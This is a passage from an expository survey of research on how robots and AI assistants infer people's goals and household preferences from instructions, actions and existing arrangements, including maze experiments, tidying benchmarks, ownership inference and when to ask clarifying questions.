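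It also did about 6 percentage points better than an assistant that always asked, but only when it had examples of other users' preferences. Without them, the two were about equal, though the one that always asked needed 11 times as many questions. The users were language models, and Nguyen-Hien and colleagues say tests with real people are an important next step.

Asking is less useful if the person can easily correct a mistake afterwards. In a separate question-answering test, only Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' assistant needed fewer questions and corrections in total once users could correct its answers. General reasoning models adapted poorly, and usually asked for less clarification when they had more time to think. If the robot wrongly takes the umbrella box to the cellar, Dana can have it back in a minute, so the robot might reasonably act first. But it should be much more willing to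 ask before doing anything that could break the vase. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) proves that, under standard assumptions, an agent can learn to act well in environments with irreversible mistakes by asking a mentor, and that it needs to ask less often over time.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' model draws the user's wishes and the initial state of the home independently, so nothing in the kitchen can be evidence of what the user wants. If the two were linked, the assistant could infer which milk the user wants from a half-empty carton of oat milk in the fridge, without having to ask.

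## Keys and doors: inferring a shared goal from instructions and actions

Suppose Dana asks the robot to take the boxes to the cellar, then picks up the box of umbrellas herself and puts it on the shelf by the door. The robot can now tell, without asking, that she didn't mean that box. People can speak loosely because their next actions often clarify what they meant.

In *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions*, Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023) modeled how an onlooker combines evidence from actions and instructions. They used a game called Doors, Keys & Gems, in which a person and a robot move around a maze to fetch one of four colored gems. Only the person can pick up gems. A key opens one door of its own color and is then used up, and the players can pass each other keys when they stand side by side. The onlooker knows the rules and sees the whole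 maze, but doesn't know which gem the team is after.

### One plan for two players

In a full account of such a team, the robot has to work out what the person wants, the person may choose their words with that in mind, and the robot may allow for this in turn. Ying and colleagues avoid this regress by treating the person and the robot as a single planner with one goal and one joint plan. Taken literally, this is odd, because the person would have no reason to say anything if both players already knew the plan. The researchers defend it as an approximation that takes far less reasoning, and as a plausible description of how teammates think, with each asking what "we" must want given what we have said and done.

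For each gem $g$, the model computes a joint plan $\pi_g$, which gives the probability of every move by either player. This is the Boltzmann formula again, and a move is less probable the more it adds to the cost of reaching the gem. The onlooker then multiplies likelihoods, as in the example of the clean rug:

$$P(g \mid u, a) \propto P(g)\; P(u \mid \pi_g) \prod_{t} P(a_{1,t} \mid \pi_g)\, P(a_{2,t} \mid \pi_g)$$

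Here $u$ is the instruction, $a_{1,t}$ is the person's move at time $t$ and $a_{2,t}$ is the robot's. The program keeps a weight for each gem, multiplies it by the probability of each new move, and rescales the weights so they add up to 1.

The difficult factor is $P(u \mid \pi_g)$, because people can phrase the same request in countless ways. The model estimates it in three steps:

1. Follow the cheapest plan for gem $g$ to the end.
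2. List the robot's important actions in that plan, such as unlocking a door or handing over a key, and leave out ordinary steps.
3. Give a language model this list, with seven examples of how such lists turn into requests, and read off the probability of the exact words the person used.

The model also assumes a 95% chance that the person speaks if the list contains anything, and a 5% chance if it is empty.

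The language model, a small version of GPT-3, serves only as a likelihood function, estimating how likely someone with a given plan is to say certain words. The planner determines which gems would make that plan sensible, so the language model doesn't have to infer the person's goal. Because a language model assigns a probability to any sentence, this method doesn't need a list of possible sentences, unlike the robot in the rug example, which needed a list of what Dana might have said.

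### One maze from start to finish

In one of the mazes, the person can walk straight to the green gem. The robot and the other three gems are behind a red door and a blue door. The red gem is closer to the red door, and the yellow and blue gems are closer to the blue one. The person says, "Can you unlock the blue door for me?"

With invented figures for the language model's scores, the calculation goes like this:

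| Gem | Chance of speaking | Chance of these words, if speaking | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0.05 | 0.001 | 0.00005 | under 0.1% |
| Red | 0.95 | 0.001 | 0.00095 | 0.5% |
| Yellow | 0.95 | 0.1 | 0.095 | 49.7% |
| Blue | 0.95 | 0.1 | 0.095 | 49.7% |

Someone who wanted the green gem wouldn't need help, and someone who wanted the red gem would have asked for the other door. The request leaves the yellow and blue gems equally likely.

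The robot then fetches the blue key and unlocks the door. Both plans require this, so it doesn't help tell whether the person wants the yellow gem or the blue one. Next, the person heads for the blue gem. Suppose each step towards it is a step away from the yellow one. Somebody who wanted the yellow gem would waste two steps each time they moved that way, one out and one back. If those are the only two directions and $\beta = 1$, they would move towards the blue gem 12% of the time, compared with 88% for somebody who wanted it. The probability that the person wants the blue gem rises to 88% after one such step and 98% after two.

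An onlooker who didn't hear the request has to start by giving each of the four gems a 25% chance of being the goal, then learn from the robot's actions what someone who heard the request knew from the start. When the robot picked up the blue key, these onlookers had begun to doubt that the team wanted the red gem but still thought it might want the green one. They reached the same judgments as people who had heard the request, but only when the robot unlocked the door.

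### What the layout contributes

The layout of the maze is context, not a trace, because neither player placed the gems or the doors. Before anyone speaks or moves, the layout gives no reason to favor one gem over another. A robot that mistook the locked red door for a trace might conclude that the person wanted to keep others out of that room. It could make the same mistake with the previous tenant's lock on Dana's pantry.

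But the layout determines which goals the person's words and moves are evidence for. If the red gem were closer to the blue door, the same request would leave three gems as possible goals instead of two. If both doors opened onto the same short corridor, it would hardly matter which door the person named.

During the game, the players add traces to this context. An onlooker who arrives late and finds the blue door open and its key gone could reason backward, as with the cookie crumbs, to conclude that the team probably isn't after the green gem. The open door gives no new information to an onlooker who has watched from the start, because the move that opened it is already in the product.

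### What people inferred

Ying and colleagues tested the model on 20 scenarios set in six mazes. Each scenario began with an instruction. They recruited 120 people in the US and showed the instructions to half of them. The animation paused at four or five points, and participants selected every gem they thought might be the team's goal.

The model's probabilities correlated with people's average judgments at 0.965 with instructions and 0.925 without. The probabilities from a version that ignored the instructions still correlated at 0.87 with the judgments of people who had seen them. Most of the agreement therefore doesn't depend on modeling language, partly because the later judgments in each scenario are easy, since the team is nearly at the gem by then.

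The effect of the instruction is clearer in the average probability that people and the model gave to the correct gem:

| | First judgment | Middle judgment | Last judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with the instruction | 51% | 56% | 94% |
| People without it | 23% | 44% | 92% |
| Model with the instruction | 64% | 65% | 99% |
| Model without it | 25% | 55% | 98% |

People who had heard a one-sentence instruction and seen no moves inferred the goal better than people who had watched half the scenario without an instruction. Those who heard the instruction learned little more from the first half of the moves and needed the second half to tell which gem was the goal. The instruction also made people agree more with one another, reducing the standard deviation of their answers from 0.188 to 0.150.

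The researchers chose the value of $\beta$ that best matched these same judgments, which makes the model look slightly more accurate than it is, though many other values fit nearly as well. A more serious weakness is the assumption that people act efficiently and mention only actions from the most efficient plan. Ying and colleagues noticed that the model's inferences could be wrong if the person stood still for a few extra steps. Someone who prefers to let the robot do the walking could cause similar errors.

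### An assistant that acts before it is sure

*Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) presents an assistant called CLIPS. It infers the goal in much the same way as the onlooker, but it also has to help, so it wouldn't be much use if it waited for the second half of the moves, as an onlooker can.

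CLIPS allows for people who mention only part of what they need. In its model of speech, a person mentions a random few of the important actions in the plan, so someone who needs two red keys is still quite likely to ask for one. In a maze where the red gem requires two red keys, CLIPS fetches both.

The assistant also has to leave its own moves out of the evidence, because they come from its own decisions and not from the person's plan. The onlooker can learn from both players. But if an assistant that had stood still so far learned from its own moves too, it would infer that the team's plan doesn't require it to act, conclude that the person wants a gem they can reach alone, and keep standing still. CLIPS therefore updates only on what the person says and does.

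To choose an action, CLIPS averages the remaining cost over the goals it still considers possible:

$$a^* = \arg\min_{a} \sum_{g} P(g \mid \text{evidence})\; Q_g(s, a)$$

Here $Q_g(s,a)$ is the estimated cost of reaching gem $g$ from state $s$ if the assistant begins with action $a$. In one test, the person asks for a red door to be unlocked, but there are two red doors, and one leads to both the blue gem and the green gem. Suppose, with invented numbers, that CLIPS assigns a probability of 60% to green and 40% to blue. The other door is a shortcut to the green gem, and opening it gives a cost of 8 if the person wants green and 20 if they want blue. Opening the door that leads to both gems gives a cost of 10 either way. The average costs are 12.8 and 10, so CLIPS opens the door that leads to both, although the shortcut would be better for the likelier gem. Because CLIPS compares average costs,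 it doesn't need a separate rule for how confident it must be before it helps.

The formula is also a shortcut because it treats the goal as if it will become known right after the next move. CLIPS therefore assigns no value to an action for helping it learn the goal. Planning properly for what it might learn is usually impractical. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac identified a class of assistance games that can be solved exactly with a practical amount of computation, but the solution relies on a person who chooses moves to be informative, as a teacher would. CLIPS assumes that people speak to inform the assistant but move only to achieve their goal.

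### Does it help?

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested CLIPS on 30 maze problems and on 25 problems in VirtualHome, a simulated household with 6 to 12 possible chores. In one household problem, the person puts three plates on the table and then says, "Could you get the forks and knives?" The request doesn't include a number, but the plates make it clear that the person wants three of each.

The researchers compared CLIPS with versions that used only the instruction or only the person's actions. They also compared it with a literal assistant, which finds the easiest way to follow the instruction's literal wording, for instance by unlocking the nearest blue door. In the maze results below, "correct help" is the share of the keys and doors an assistant chose that were the right ones.

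| | Probability given to the correct gem | Correct help | Length of the whole task, relative to CLIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 74% | 97% | 1.00 |
| Instruction only | 55% | 90% | 1.26 |
| Actions only | 31% | 43% | 1.68 |
| Literal | – | 65% | 1.55 |
| GPT-4V | 29% | 39% | – |
| People | 67% | 83% | – |

CLIPS could not have reached 100% in the first column, because some problems don't contain enough information to identify the gem. It didn't need to identify the gem every time, because the right help is often the same for several gems. In the household problems, CLIPS assigned 63% probability to the correct goal, compared with 37% from the instruction alone and 25% from actions alone. The literal assistant took about one and a half times as long as CLIPS.

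These numbers probably overstate how much CLIPS would help a real person. The researchers wrote the problems to require context, which puts a literal assistant at a disadvantage, and the simulated person who received the help followed the kind of joint plan that CLIPS expects. CLIPS also checks every possible goal one by one, which works for four gems or a dozen chores but not for everything Dana might want.

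The comparison with GPT-4V, an early version of GPT-4 that accepts images, is the least informative. GPT-4V received only the last frame of each animation and no examples to learn from, and much better models have replaced it.

### Inverse planning or a direct question

If newer models are good enough, an assistant could skip the planner and ask a language model what the person wants. *Theory of Mind in Action* (2025) takes this approach to the same game. The prompt explains the rules, shows the maze as a grid of letters, and includes a warning that instructions may be too vague to take at face value.

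*Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025) provides a closer comparison. It introduces a hybrid called LIRAS, in which a fairly small model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, translates the rules and pictures into a formal planning language. Ordinary inverse planning then does the inference. This removes one of the main objections to inverse planning, that somebody has to program each new environment by hand.

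The researchers tested LIRAS and several directly prompted models against 100 people's judgments about mazes with different rules. The best prompted model was o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI. The table shows correlations with people's judgments.

| Version of the game | o3, prompted directly | LIRAS |
|---|---|---|
| Two players | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| One player, usual rules | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| Each door needs two keys | 0.73 | 0.74 |
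| Keys open doors of a different color | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| One key opens every door of its color | 0.52 | 0.75 |

The two are about equal in most rows, but not in the last, and both agree with people roughly as well as one half of the participants agreed with the other half. In one of the last row's mazes, the player passes up some nearby blue keys and heads for another one. Under the usual rules, this suggests the player wants gem B. If the key is reusable, it also opens both doors on the way to gem A, so A and B should be about equally likely. People and LIRAS changed their answers accordingly, but the prompted models still favored B. On two older kinds of puzzle, about food trucks and about an astronaut crossing different terrains, o3 was well behind on three of the four questions.

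Ying, Truong and colleagues also gave Gemini the formal description it had written and asked it for the answer without running the planner. The correlation in the two-player game fell from 0.78 to 0.53, and with keys of a different color it fell to −0.11. So for this model, a good description of the problem wasn't enough on its own. The researchers didn't run this test with o3, so we don't know whether the same is true of it.

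Other hybrids rely more on the language model. In *AutoToM*, the model proposes the possible goals and beliefs and estimates each probability in Bayes' rule, so no formal planner is needed. The system in *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) likewise considers what a person would do under each candidate preference, then updates on what they did. These methods suit situations that are easy to describe in words. When Ying, Truong and colleagues tried *AutoToM* on their mazes, it mostly failed because the vision models couldn't describe the pictures accurately.

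An assistant also needs to guess a person's goal more accurately as it sees more of their actions. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (Gusmão, Oren and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 4 planning problems, including stacking blocks and delivering packages. Each model received a list of candidate goals and some of the actions from a plan, but no instruction. The researchers compared the models with a simple program based on *landmarks*, the actions that every plan for a given goal must include. The program scores each goal by the fraction of its landmarks that have appeared so far. The table shows how often each method's top-ranked goals included the correct one.

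| Share of actions shown | Landmarks | GPT-OSS | GPT-5.4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45% | 67% | 47% | 44% |
| 50% | 69% | 77% | 45% | 36% |
| 100% | 99% | 97% | 79% | 45% |

GPT-OSS, a small model that anyone can download, looks best with 10% of the actions only because it named almost five goals per problem, while the landmark program named 1.3. By the end, GPT-OSS named about one goal and was nearly always right. GPT-4o did no better with ten times as many actions. A fourth model, Qwen 3.5, often returned no usable answer.

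Gusmão and colleagues conclude that the models differ in their ability to integrate evidence, since all of them know what blocks and packages are. They had required each model to give its scores before its explanation, so that writing the explanation couldn't influence the scores. But GPT-OSS produced roughly 7,000 to 11,000 tokens per problem, compared with about 1,200 for GPT-5.4, so GPT-OSS had presumably worked through the problem before giving any scores. The results may therefore partly reflect how long each model thought. Thinking longer isn't sufficient, though, because Qwen 3.5 produced even more text.

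On this evidence, explicit inverse planning is the better choice where the rules and the possible goals can be written down. It responds correctly when a rule changes, and it supplies the probabilities that CLIPS needs to choose a door. The landmark program also took only a few seconds per problem. But the advantage over prompting has shrunk a lot since GPT-4V, and these tests don't include the newest models. Dana's home has no written rules and no fixed list of goals like the four gems, so a language model would at least have to generate a list of things she might want before any planner could compare them.

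### Preferences that apply to the next task

The person in the maze stops caring about keys once they have the gem, but other preferences last. If Dana wants coffee kept away from her laptop today, she will want the same tomorrow with a different mug. For lasting preferences, researchers combine language with demonstrations to learn a reward function that the robot can reuse.

Hwang and colleagues' system for the "Stay away" example discourages the reward from depending on anything a language model labels irrelevant. Deleting those parts of the scene worked much worse, probably because the robot lost something it needed whenever the language model made a mistake.

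They also tested how well a demonstration can complete a vague instruction, such as "Stay close" or just "Table". The language model's suggestions included the intended instruction 76% of the time. On a real robot arm, with 1,200 demonstrations by two experts, the system's learned rewards led to choices with 45% less regret than an earlier method's. The experts' demonstrations were meant to show a definite preference, so Dana's would probably be less clear.

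*GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) instead starts with demonstrations and uses a language model to describe the goal behind them. Suppose a person shows a robot how to pack a paintbrush for an art class. The language model compares the demonstration with what the robot would have done otherwise and produces a description of the purpose, such as "pack art supplies". When the robot later encounters molding clay, the language model classifies it as serving the same purpose, and the robot scores it as if it were the paintbrush. A system that matched objects by appearance would pack a dish scrubber, and one that matched them by name would pack a toothbrush.

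In simulated tests with more than 50 unfamiliar objects, GIFT was better than these alternatives at predicting which of two trajectories the person would prefer. It improved on the next best method by 20% for packing a bag and filling a drawer, and by 7% for two simpler tasks.

However, this works only if the purpose is described at the right level of generality. Keeping a coffee cup away from a laptop could mean "avoid laptops", which rules out carrying a book past the laptop, or "keep liquids away from electronics", which allows it. GIFT settles on one description and doesn't track its uncertainty. CLIPS would have kept both possibilities open, and a few words from Dana could decide between them.

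### Getting people to reveal their goal

When two goals remain possible, the robot can ask which one the person has in mind. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) describes a cooking assistant called BALI that combines what people say with what they do, and doesn't need a fixed list of goals. In the paper's example, a person asks for a quick Italian dinner, boils some water and adds pasta. The ingredients allow several sauces, so BALI asks whether the person wants red or white sauce, then fetches a tomato. It asks only when it expects to learn enough to justify the interruption. BALI made significantly fewer mistakes than the methods it was compared with.

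Questions may be especially useful if the person is wrong about the situation. In the mazes, everyone can see where the keys are. *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (2026) describes test problems in which the robot doesn't know the person's goals and the person has false beliefs about the starting state. Four language models had to identify the goals, either immediately or after questioning a fifth model that played the person.

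A robot can also learn more without saying anything, by choosing its own actions so that the person's next one will be revealing. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026), in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, call a state a *critical decision point* if people with different goals would do different things there. They measure this by adding up the disagreement between every pair of goals:

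$$M(s) = \sum_{i<j} D\big(\pi_{g_i}(\cdot \mid s),\; \pi_{g_j}(\cdot \mid s)\big)$$

where $D$ is the distance between two probability distributions over the person's next action. In the maze, the blue doorway is such a point if the paths to the yellow and blue gems separate behind it. By unlocking the door promptly, the robot helps with either gem and also finds out sooner which one the person wants.

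The main example is a cook who may be making a salad or a stew. The robot brings over the remaining ingredients, which are useful for both dishes, rather than putting the tomato in the pan, which would be a mistake if the cook wants salad. This leaves the cook with little to do except put the kale in the bowl or the pan.

In simulations with 30 recipes, which took 18.7 steps on average, this robot added 0.7 unnecessary steps. A robot that simply tried to gain as much information as possible added 7.0, because it often committed to a specific ingredient too early. A robot that estimated the goal without trying to influence the cook added 11.0.

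The simulated cooks always followed a valid recipe, though, and the test on a real robot consisted of two meals with one of the researchers as the cook. The method also assumes that the person has a goal from the start and keeps it. Someone who hasn't decided what to eat might make a salad because the robot has just put a bowl in front of them. The robot would count the choice as evidence that they had wanted salad all along.

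## Tidying a home: learning from past arrangements and half-filled shelves

When Dana asks the robot to put the shopping away and then goes upstairs, it can't learn where things belong by watching what she does next. It has to combine its memory of how she arranged the pantry before (demonstrations) with what it sees in the half-full pantry now (traces).

A robot that knows how kitchens are usually arranged will still often choose the wrong drawer or cupboard. *Break Out the Silverware* (Levi Richter, Mirsky and Glickman, 2025) collected kitchen photographs from 74 people who had marked where they kept a particular item, such as a bottle opener, painkillers or a screwdriver. Three other people, working from the photographs, picked the right drawer or cupboard 27%, 36% and 38% of the time. A random choice was right 6% of the time, and the best AI system was right 23% of the time. Newer models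 may do better, but the three people presumably knew a lot about kitchens and still got most answers wrong, probably because they lacked information about each household.

### Loose objects and a partly filled shelf

*Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context* (Ramachandruni and Chernova, 2025) turned the problem into a benchmark called PARSEC. An arrangement is a list of pairs, each naming an object and the surface it is on. The robot gets some loose objects, the current arrangement (which may be empty), and a few earlier arrangements by the same person. It has to put the loose objects where that person would have put them.

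The earlier arrangements may be demonstrations, like the bag Dana unpacked while the robot watched, or traces, if the robot just photographs the pantry every Friday. PARSEC supplies only finished arrangements, so in either case the robot can't see what the person picked up first or what they put down and then moved.

To build the dataset, 72 online workers each arranged six sets of objects in one of five settings (a pantry, fridge, bathroom cabinet, dresser or display shelf). That gave 432 arrangements of 93 kinds of objects. The researchers held back one arrangement as the answer, used the person's other five as history, and removed objects from the answer to create a partly filled shelf. Repeating this in different ways produced 110,000 examples.

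People were less consistent than the simulated users in earlier datasets, who followed rules such as "put produce on the middle shelf". In one of the paper's examples, someone puts peanut butter on different shelves at different times, although they prefer it next to the bread.

### Rules that allow more than one place

Robots have been learning people's tidying habits for over a decade. *Collaborative Filtering for Predicting User Preferences for Organizing Objects* (2015) predicted where someone would put an object from how they had arranged other things and how other people arranged theirs, much as a shop recommends products. Later systems included NeatNet, which learned a compact description of a person's tidying style, and TidyBot, which used a language model to summarize an example arrangement as rules. Neither used what was already on the shelves, while ConSOR used only that. APRICOT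 used both past arrangements and the shelves' current contents, and asked the person about anything ambiguous.

Ramachandruni and Chernova's own model, ContextSortLM, also uses both sources, but asks no questions:

1. A language model writes a set of rules for each earlier arrangement.
2. It merges them into one structured list, which emphasizes what goes with what and can give an object several acceptable places.
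3. The current contents become lines of computer code, each of which places one object on one surface.
4. The language model continues the code with the loose objects.

The second step is there because people are inconsistent. Simply joining the rules from different days could produce contradictions, and a summary in ordinary prose tends to overgeneralize.

The table shows how often each method chose the same surface as the person. The last column gives results for a category of furniture that the methods needing training had never seen.

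| Method | Earlier arrangements | Current contents | New person | New person and new category of furniture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ContextSortLM | Yes | Yes | 59% | 59% |
| APRICOT, without its questions | Yes | Yes | 53% | 53% |
| TidyBot | One, chosen at random | No | 44% | 44% |
| ConSOR | No | Yes | 37% | 31% |
| Collaborative filtering | Yes | No | 28% | 28% |
| NeatNet | Yes | No | 28% | – |
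| Collaborative filtering, extended | Yes | Yes | 23% | – |

Ramachandruni and Chernova conclude that a robot should combine the two sources. That is sensible, but the table supports it less strongly than it appears to. TidyBot was given one earlier arrangement and ContextSortLM was given five, so the difference between their results isn't due only to the current contents. The top three methods are the three that use a large language model, and the method that came last had both sources. General knowledge about objects seems to matter at least as much as having both sources.

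When the shelves were empty, ContextSortLM had only the earlier arrangements to work from, but it still made the fewest errors on average. ConSOR, which doesn't use earlier arrangements, did about as well as TidyBot once 8 or 12 objects were in place. ContextSortLM was still the best on average on these fuller shelves, but its results varied a lot. It sometimes relied too heavily on its written preferences and grouped objects that didn't belong together.

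A score of 59% probably understates how useful the robot would be. If Dana keeps mugs on the left and bowls on the right, and the robot does the reverse on an empty shelf, it scores zero even though it has kept the mugs together and the bowls together. On emptier shelves, the methods were better at grouping objects than at choosing which surface to put them on.

The researchers also showed 108 online raters a person's earlier arrangements and asked which of four methods' results matched that person's preferences perfectly, allowing more than one choice. On furniture with several types of surface, 61% chose ContextSortLM's result and 7% chose APRICOT's. On plain shelves, APRICOT was slightly ahead, by 45% to 41% on shelves in a column and 43% to 38% on shelves in a grid. Each percentage comes from only a few dozen judgments, made by strangers rather than the person whose shelf it was. When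 raters ranked the four results, few differences were significant. Raters accepted most variations but objected to irrelevant objects in places with a special purpose, such as a fridge's vegetable drawer.

### Where a large tin of tomatoes goes

Suppose Dana's tins now take up two shelves. The left one holds small tins of tomatoes, so she seems to group by food. The right one holds large tins of beans, peaches and chickpeas, so she seems to group by size. The robot is holding a large tin of tomatoes.

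Two rules fit these shelves equally well. Either tomatoes go on the left whatever their size, or large tins go on the right whatever they contain. Neither shelf holds a large tin of tomatoes, so each rule is still 50% likely.

An earlier arrangement can help show which rule Dana uses if it includes such a tin. Suppose Dana follows her rule 80% of the time and the robot remembers a large tin of tomatoes on the left. The probability that she uses the food rule rises to 80%. The probability that she would put the new tin on the left is then 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%.

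Now suppose there is also a large tin of tomatoes on the right-hand shelf. It is equally strong evidence for the size rule, so the probability of the food rule falls back to 50%. But perhaps the left shelf was full when Dana put that tin away. She would then have used the right shelf under either rule, and the probability of the food rule should stay at 80%. The robot can't tell whether the left shelf was full, because Dana has eaten several tins since and there is now a gap.

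PARSEC doesn't test for this problem. Its partly filled shelves are finished arrangements with some objects removed, so every remaining object is where the person put it in the arrangement the robot has to reproduce. Real shelves also hold things that ended up there because there was no room elsewhere.

### Passing on the close calls

Collin and Ayub (2026), in *Abstention-Aware Personalized Object Rearrangement via Uncertainty-Guided LLM Assistance*, present a system called APOLLO, which makes the clear decisions itself and passes the close ones to a language model. It trains a small model for each person and room, using only that person's earlier arrangements there. The small model represents every object $x$ and surface $s$ by a list of 32 numbers, and scores each possible placement:

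$$\text{score}(x, s) = E(x) \cdot \big(E(s) + c_s + \alpha_s\, g\big) + b_s$$

$E(x)$ and $E(s)$ are the lists for the object and the surface, $c_s$ is the average of the lists for everything now on the surface, and $g$ summarizes the whole scene. The number $\alpha_s$, between 0 and 1, sets how much the rest of the scene matters for this surface, and $b_s$ makes some surfaces more likely in general. Training on the earlier arrangements sets the lists, and the current contents enter through $c_s$ and $g$.

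The Boltzmann formula turns the scores into probabilities. If the probabilities of the two best surfaces are too close, which on PARSEC means they differ by less than 0.15, APOLLO uses a language model with ContextSortLM's prompts to decide. For the large tin, 68% and 32% differ by 0.36, so APOLLO would use the left shelf. At 50% each, it would call the language model. But the language model is given the same arrangements, which don't show that the left shelf was full last week.

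APOLLO scored 61% on PARSEC, compared with 59% for ContextSortLM, and needed the language model for only 23% of objects. Collin and Ayub chose the threshold by trying several on predictions they already had, so some of the small gain may come from the tuning. More strikingly, the small model scored 59% by itself after seeing five earlier arrangements, matching ContextSortLM, which is built on GPT-4. The small model runs in a fraction of a second on an ordinary processor, so pictures of Dana's bathroom cabinet needn't leave her home.

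APOLLO can also leave an object unplaced. If there is a screwdriver in the shopping bag, the robot shouldn't put it with the tins. The small model treats "unplaced" as one more surface and learns from earlier arrangements which objects a person leaves out.

PARSEC has no such cases, so Collin and Ayub used a language model to invent 30 users, with habits such as displaying everything or keeping very little, and to arrange 150 rooms for them. The next table shows the results, and its last row is a comparison calculated from the share of loose objects that should stay out, averaged over the ten types of user.

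| | All decisions | Objects that have a place | Objects to leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| ContextSortLM | 25% | 30% | 22% |
| Small model alone | 38% | 17% | 56% |
| APOLLO | 39% | 25% | 47% |
| Never placing anything | about 30% | 0% | 100% |

ContextSortLM does worse overall than a robot that does nothing, and APOLLO does only somewhat better. The task is hard partly because it involves whole rooms with several pieces of furniture, whereas PARSEC uses one piece at a time. The users are also fictional, and the researchers adjusted the number of objects left out, so the results are weak evidence about real homes. They do suggest that knowing where things go and knowing what to leave alone are separate skills.

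The robot leaves an object out when it predicts that the person doesn't want it put away in that room, not when it is unsure. When APOLLO is unsure, it queries a language model and never asks the person.

### Several reasons for one placement

A robot may predict placements well without modeling why people chose them. In *Explaining Why Things Go Where They Go*, Fashae, Burke and colleagues (2026) propose four reasons for choosing a place: it suits the layout of the room, it is easy to reach, it keeps related things together, or it is where other people would expect to look. They had 63 people arrange objects in a pictured kitchen and living room, then rate their agreement with statements such as "I considered how often I use each item when deciding placement."

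The answers fell into four groups that largely matched the four reasons. People were more satisfied with an arrangement if they had paid more attention to the layout or to keeping related things together. A one-standard-deviation increase in either rating roughly tripled the odds of a higher satisfaction score. Ease of reach had a smaller effect, and other people's expectations had no clear effect.

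The researchers then used the four reasons as features in a reward function, with weights from each person's questionnaire, and had a planner arrange the objects. For the four people they selected, it matched 40% and 60% of placements in the living room, and 80% and 90% in the kitchen. Two participants typically agreed on about half of the kitchen objects and under 40% of the living-room objects. The planner therefore matched a person's kitchen much better than another participant's arrangement typically would, but its worst living-room result was hardly better than that baseline.

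Different reasons can lead to the same arrangement, which limits what a robot can learn from it. Dana's mugs are next to the kettle at the front of the worktop, so she may want them near the kettle or within easy reach. If she moves the kettle to the windowsill, the mugs should move too if she wants them near it, but stay where they are if she wants them at the front of the worktop.

It is even harder to tell whether someone wants an arrangement or only tolerates it, as the woman who was too busy to clean tolerated her messy room. One participant in Fashae and colleagues' study put several items on the coffee table because the participant didn't think they belonged in a living room at all. A robot that learned from the finished scene would conclude that the items belonged on the coffee table.

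In half of the tasks, participants started from an existing layout and changed it to suit themselves. They agreed with one another about as much as when they started without one, which suggests that few left things where they were. But they only had to drag objects with a mouse, whereas in a real kitchen a bad arrangement can last for years because changing it means emptying several cupboards.

How often a person has put an object back in its place is a useful clue to whether they want it there. Dana puts her favorite mug back every day, so its place reflects hundreds of decisions. She may have pushed the fondue set into a cupboard on the day she moved in and not touched it since. Both look equally settled, but the mug's place is much better evidence of what she wants.

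A robot also has to judge when personal habits matter. *When to Personalize Household Object Search* (2026) argues that this depends on the object, because nearly everyone keeps some objects in the same kind of place, while other objects move from room to room. If the robot personalizes its search for the first kind, it risks mistaking a chance placement for a habit.

### Shelves that two people fill

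In these studies, each arrangement was made by one person. Dana has a flatmate, who may have put the large tin of tomatoes on the right-hand shelf. Suppose the flatmate puts away two-thirds of the shopping and is equally likely to use either shelf for such a tin. The probability that Dana follows the food rule then falls from 80% to 73%, rather than to the 50% it would reach if Dana had certainly shelved the tin, because the flatmate probably put it there.

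The robot can't assume that such mistakes will average out. When Collin and Ayub deliberately misplaced two of the ten objects already in a room, APOLLO's accuracy dropped by only half a percentage point. But a flatmate who always sorts by size makes systematic errors, so the more of the flatmate's tins the robot sees, the more confident it becomes in a rule that Dana doesn't follow.

Some datasets deliberately combine different people's preferences. *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (2026) adapts data in which different people marked every acceptable place for an object. It treats these annotators as a single user who prefers the place they accepted most often. This gives a test a clear right answer, but a robot that combined two flatmates' preferences this way in a shared pantry might satisfy neither of them.

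*COOL* (Huber, Hammele and Pirk, 2026) describes a robot that infers who owns each object from records of who handles it, counting drinking from a mug as stronger evidence than holding it. The robot can also conclude that an object is shared or that its owner is unknown. In a test on one simulated day in an office, it answered every question about ownership correctly, compared with 33% when it couldn't use the records.

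The last person to use something may only have borrowed it, though. *Whose Is This?* (Hashimoto, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a child using a parent's computer. The system gives a language model each person's role in the family and a week of usage records, then lists every plausible owner. A calibration step sets the cutoff for the list, aiming to include the true owner at least 80% of the time. If the system is still too uncertain, it asks the family.

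The system identified the exact set of owners for 98.8% of objects in a simulated home with three residents, though it could ask up to one question per object. In one failure, it assigned the son's cup to the mother because its guesses about other objects reinforced the mistake.

A mug's owner may not be the person who chose its shelf. To identify that person, the robot must either have seen someone put the mug away or solve a puzzle like the one about the laundry in *MARPLE*. Even if it works out that Dana sorts by food and her flatmate by size, it still has to decide where to put the tin. *Multi-User Personalisation in Human-Robot Interaction* (2025) offers a procedure in which users supply preferences and arguments, and an algorithm weighs the arguments for and against each option. The flatmates would have to state those arguments themselves, because the arrangement of the shelf doesn't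 reveal them.

### What people have to tell the robot

One solution is to tell the robot where everything belongs, as a tidying task in *RobotAgentBench* (2026) does with a "household memory". But in a real home somebody has to create that record, and people don't find it easy to know what to include.

*EgoAsk* (Hu, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) focuses on facts that a robot can't reliably learn by looking at an object, such as who owns it, what they use it for and where they usually keep it. The system runs on smart glasses, so the robot sees what the wearer sees and can ask questions during ordinary chores, not only when an instruction conflicts with the state of the room.

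A language model looks for good questions by considering what the robot might later have to do with an object. It generates two different answers to each possible question and works out how they would change the robot's choice. The system drops questions it already has answers to, then scores each remaining one from 0 to 2 for relevance to what the person is doing now and again for usefulness later. It multiplies the two scores and asks the question with the highest product, so a question that scores zero on either scale is left for later. If Dana is drinking from a mug, for example, the system might ask what she usually drinks from it.

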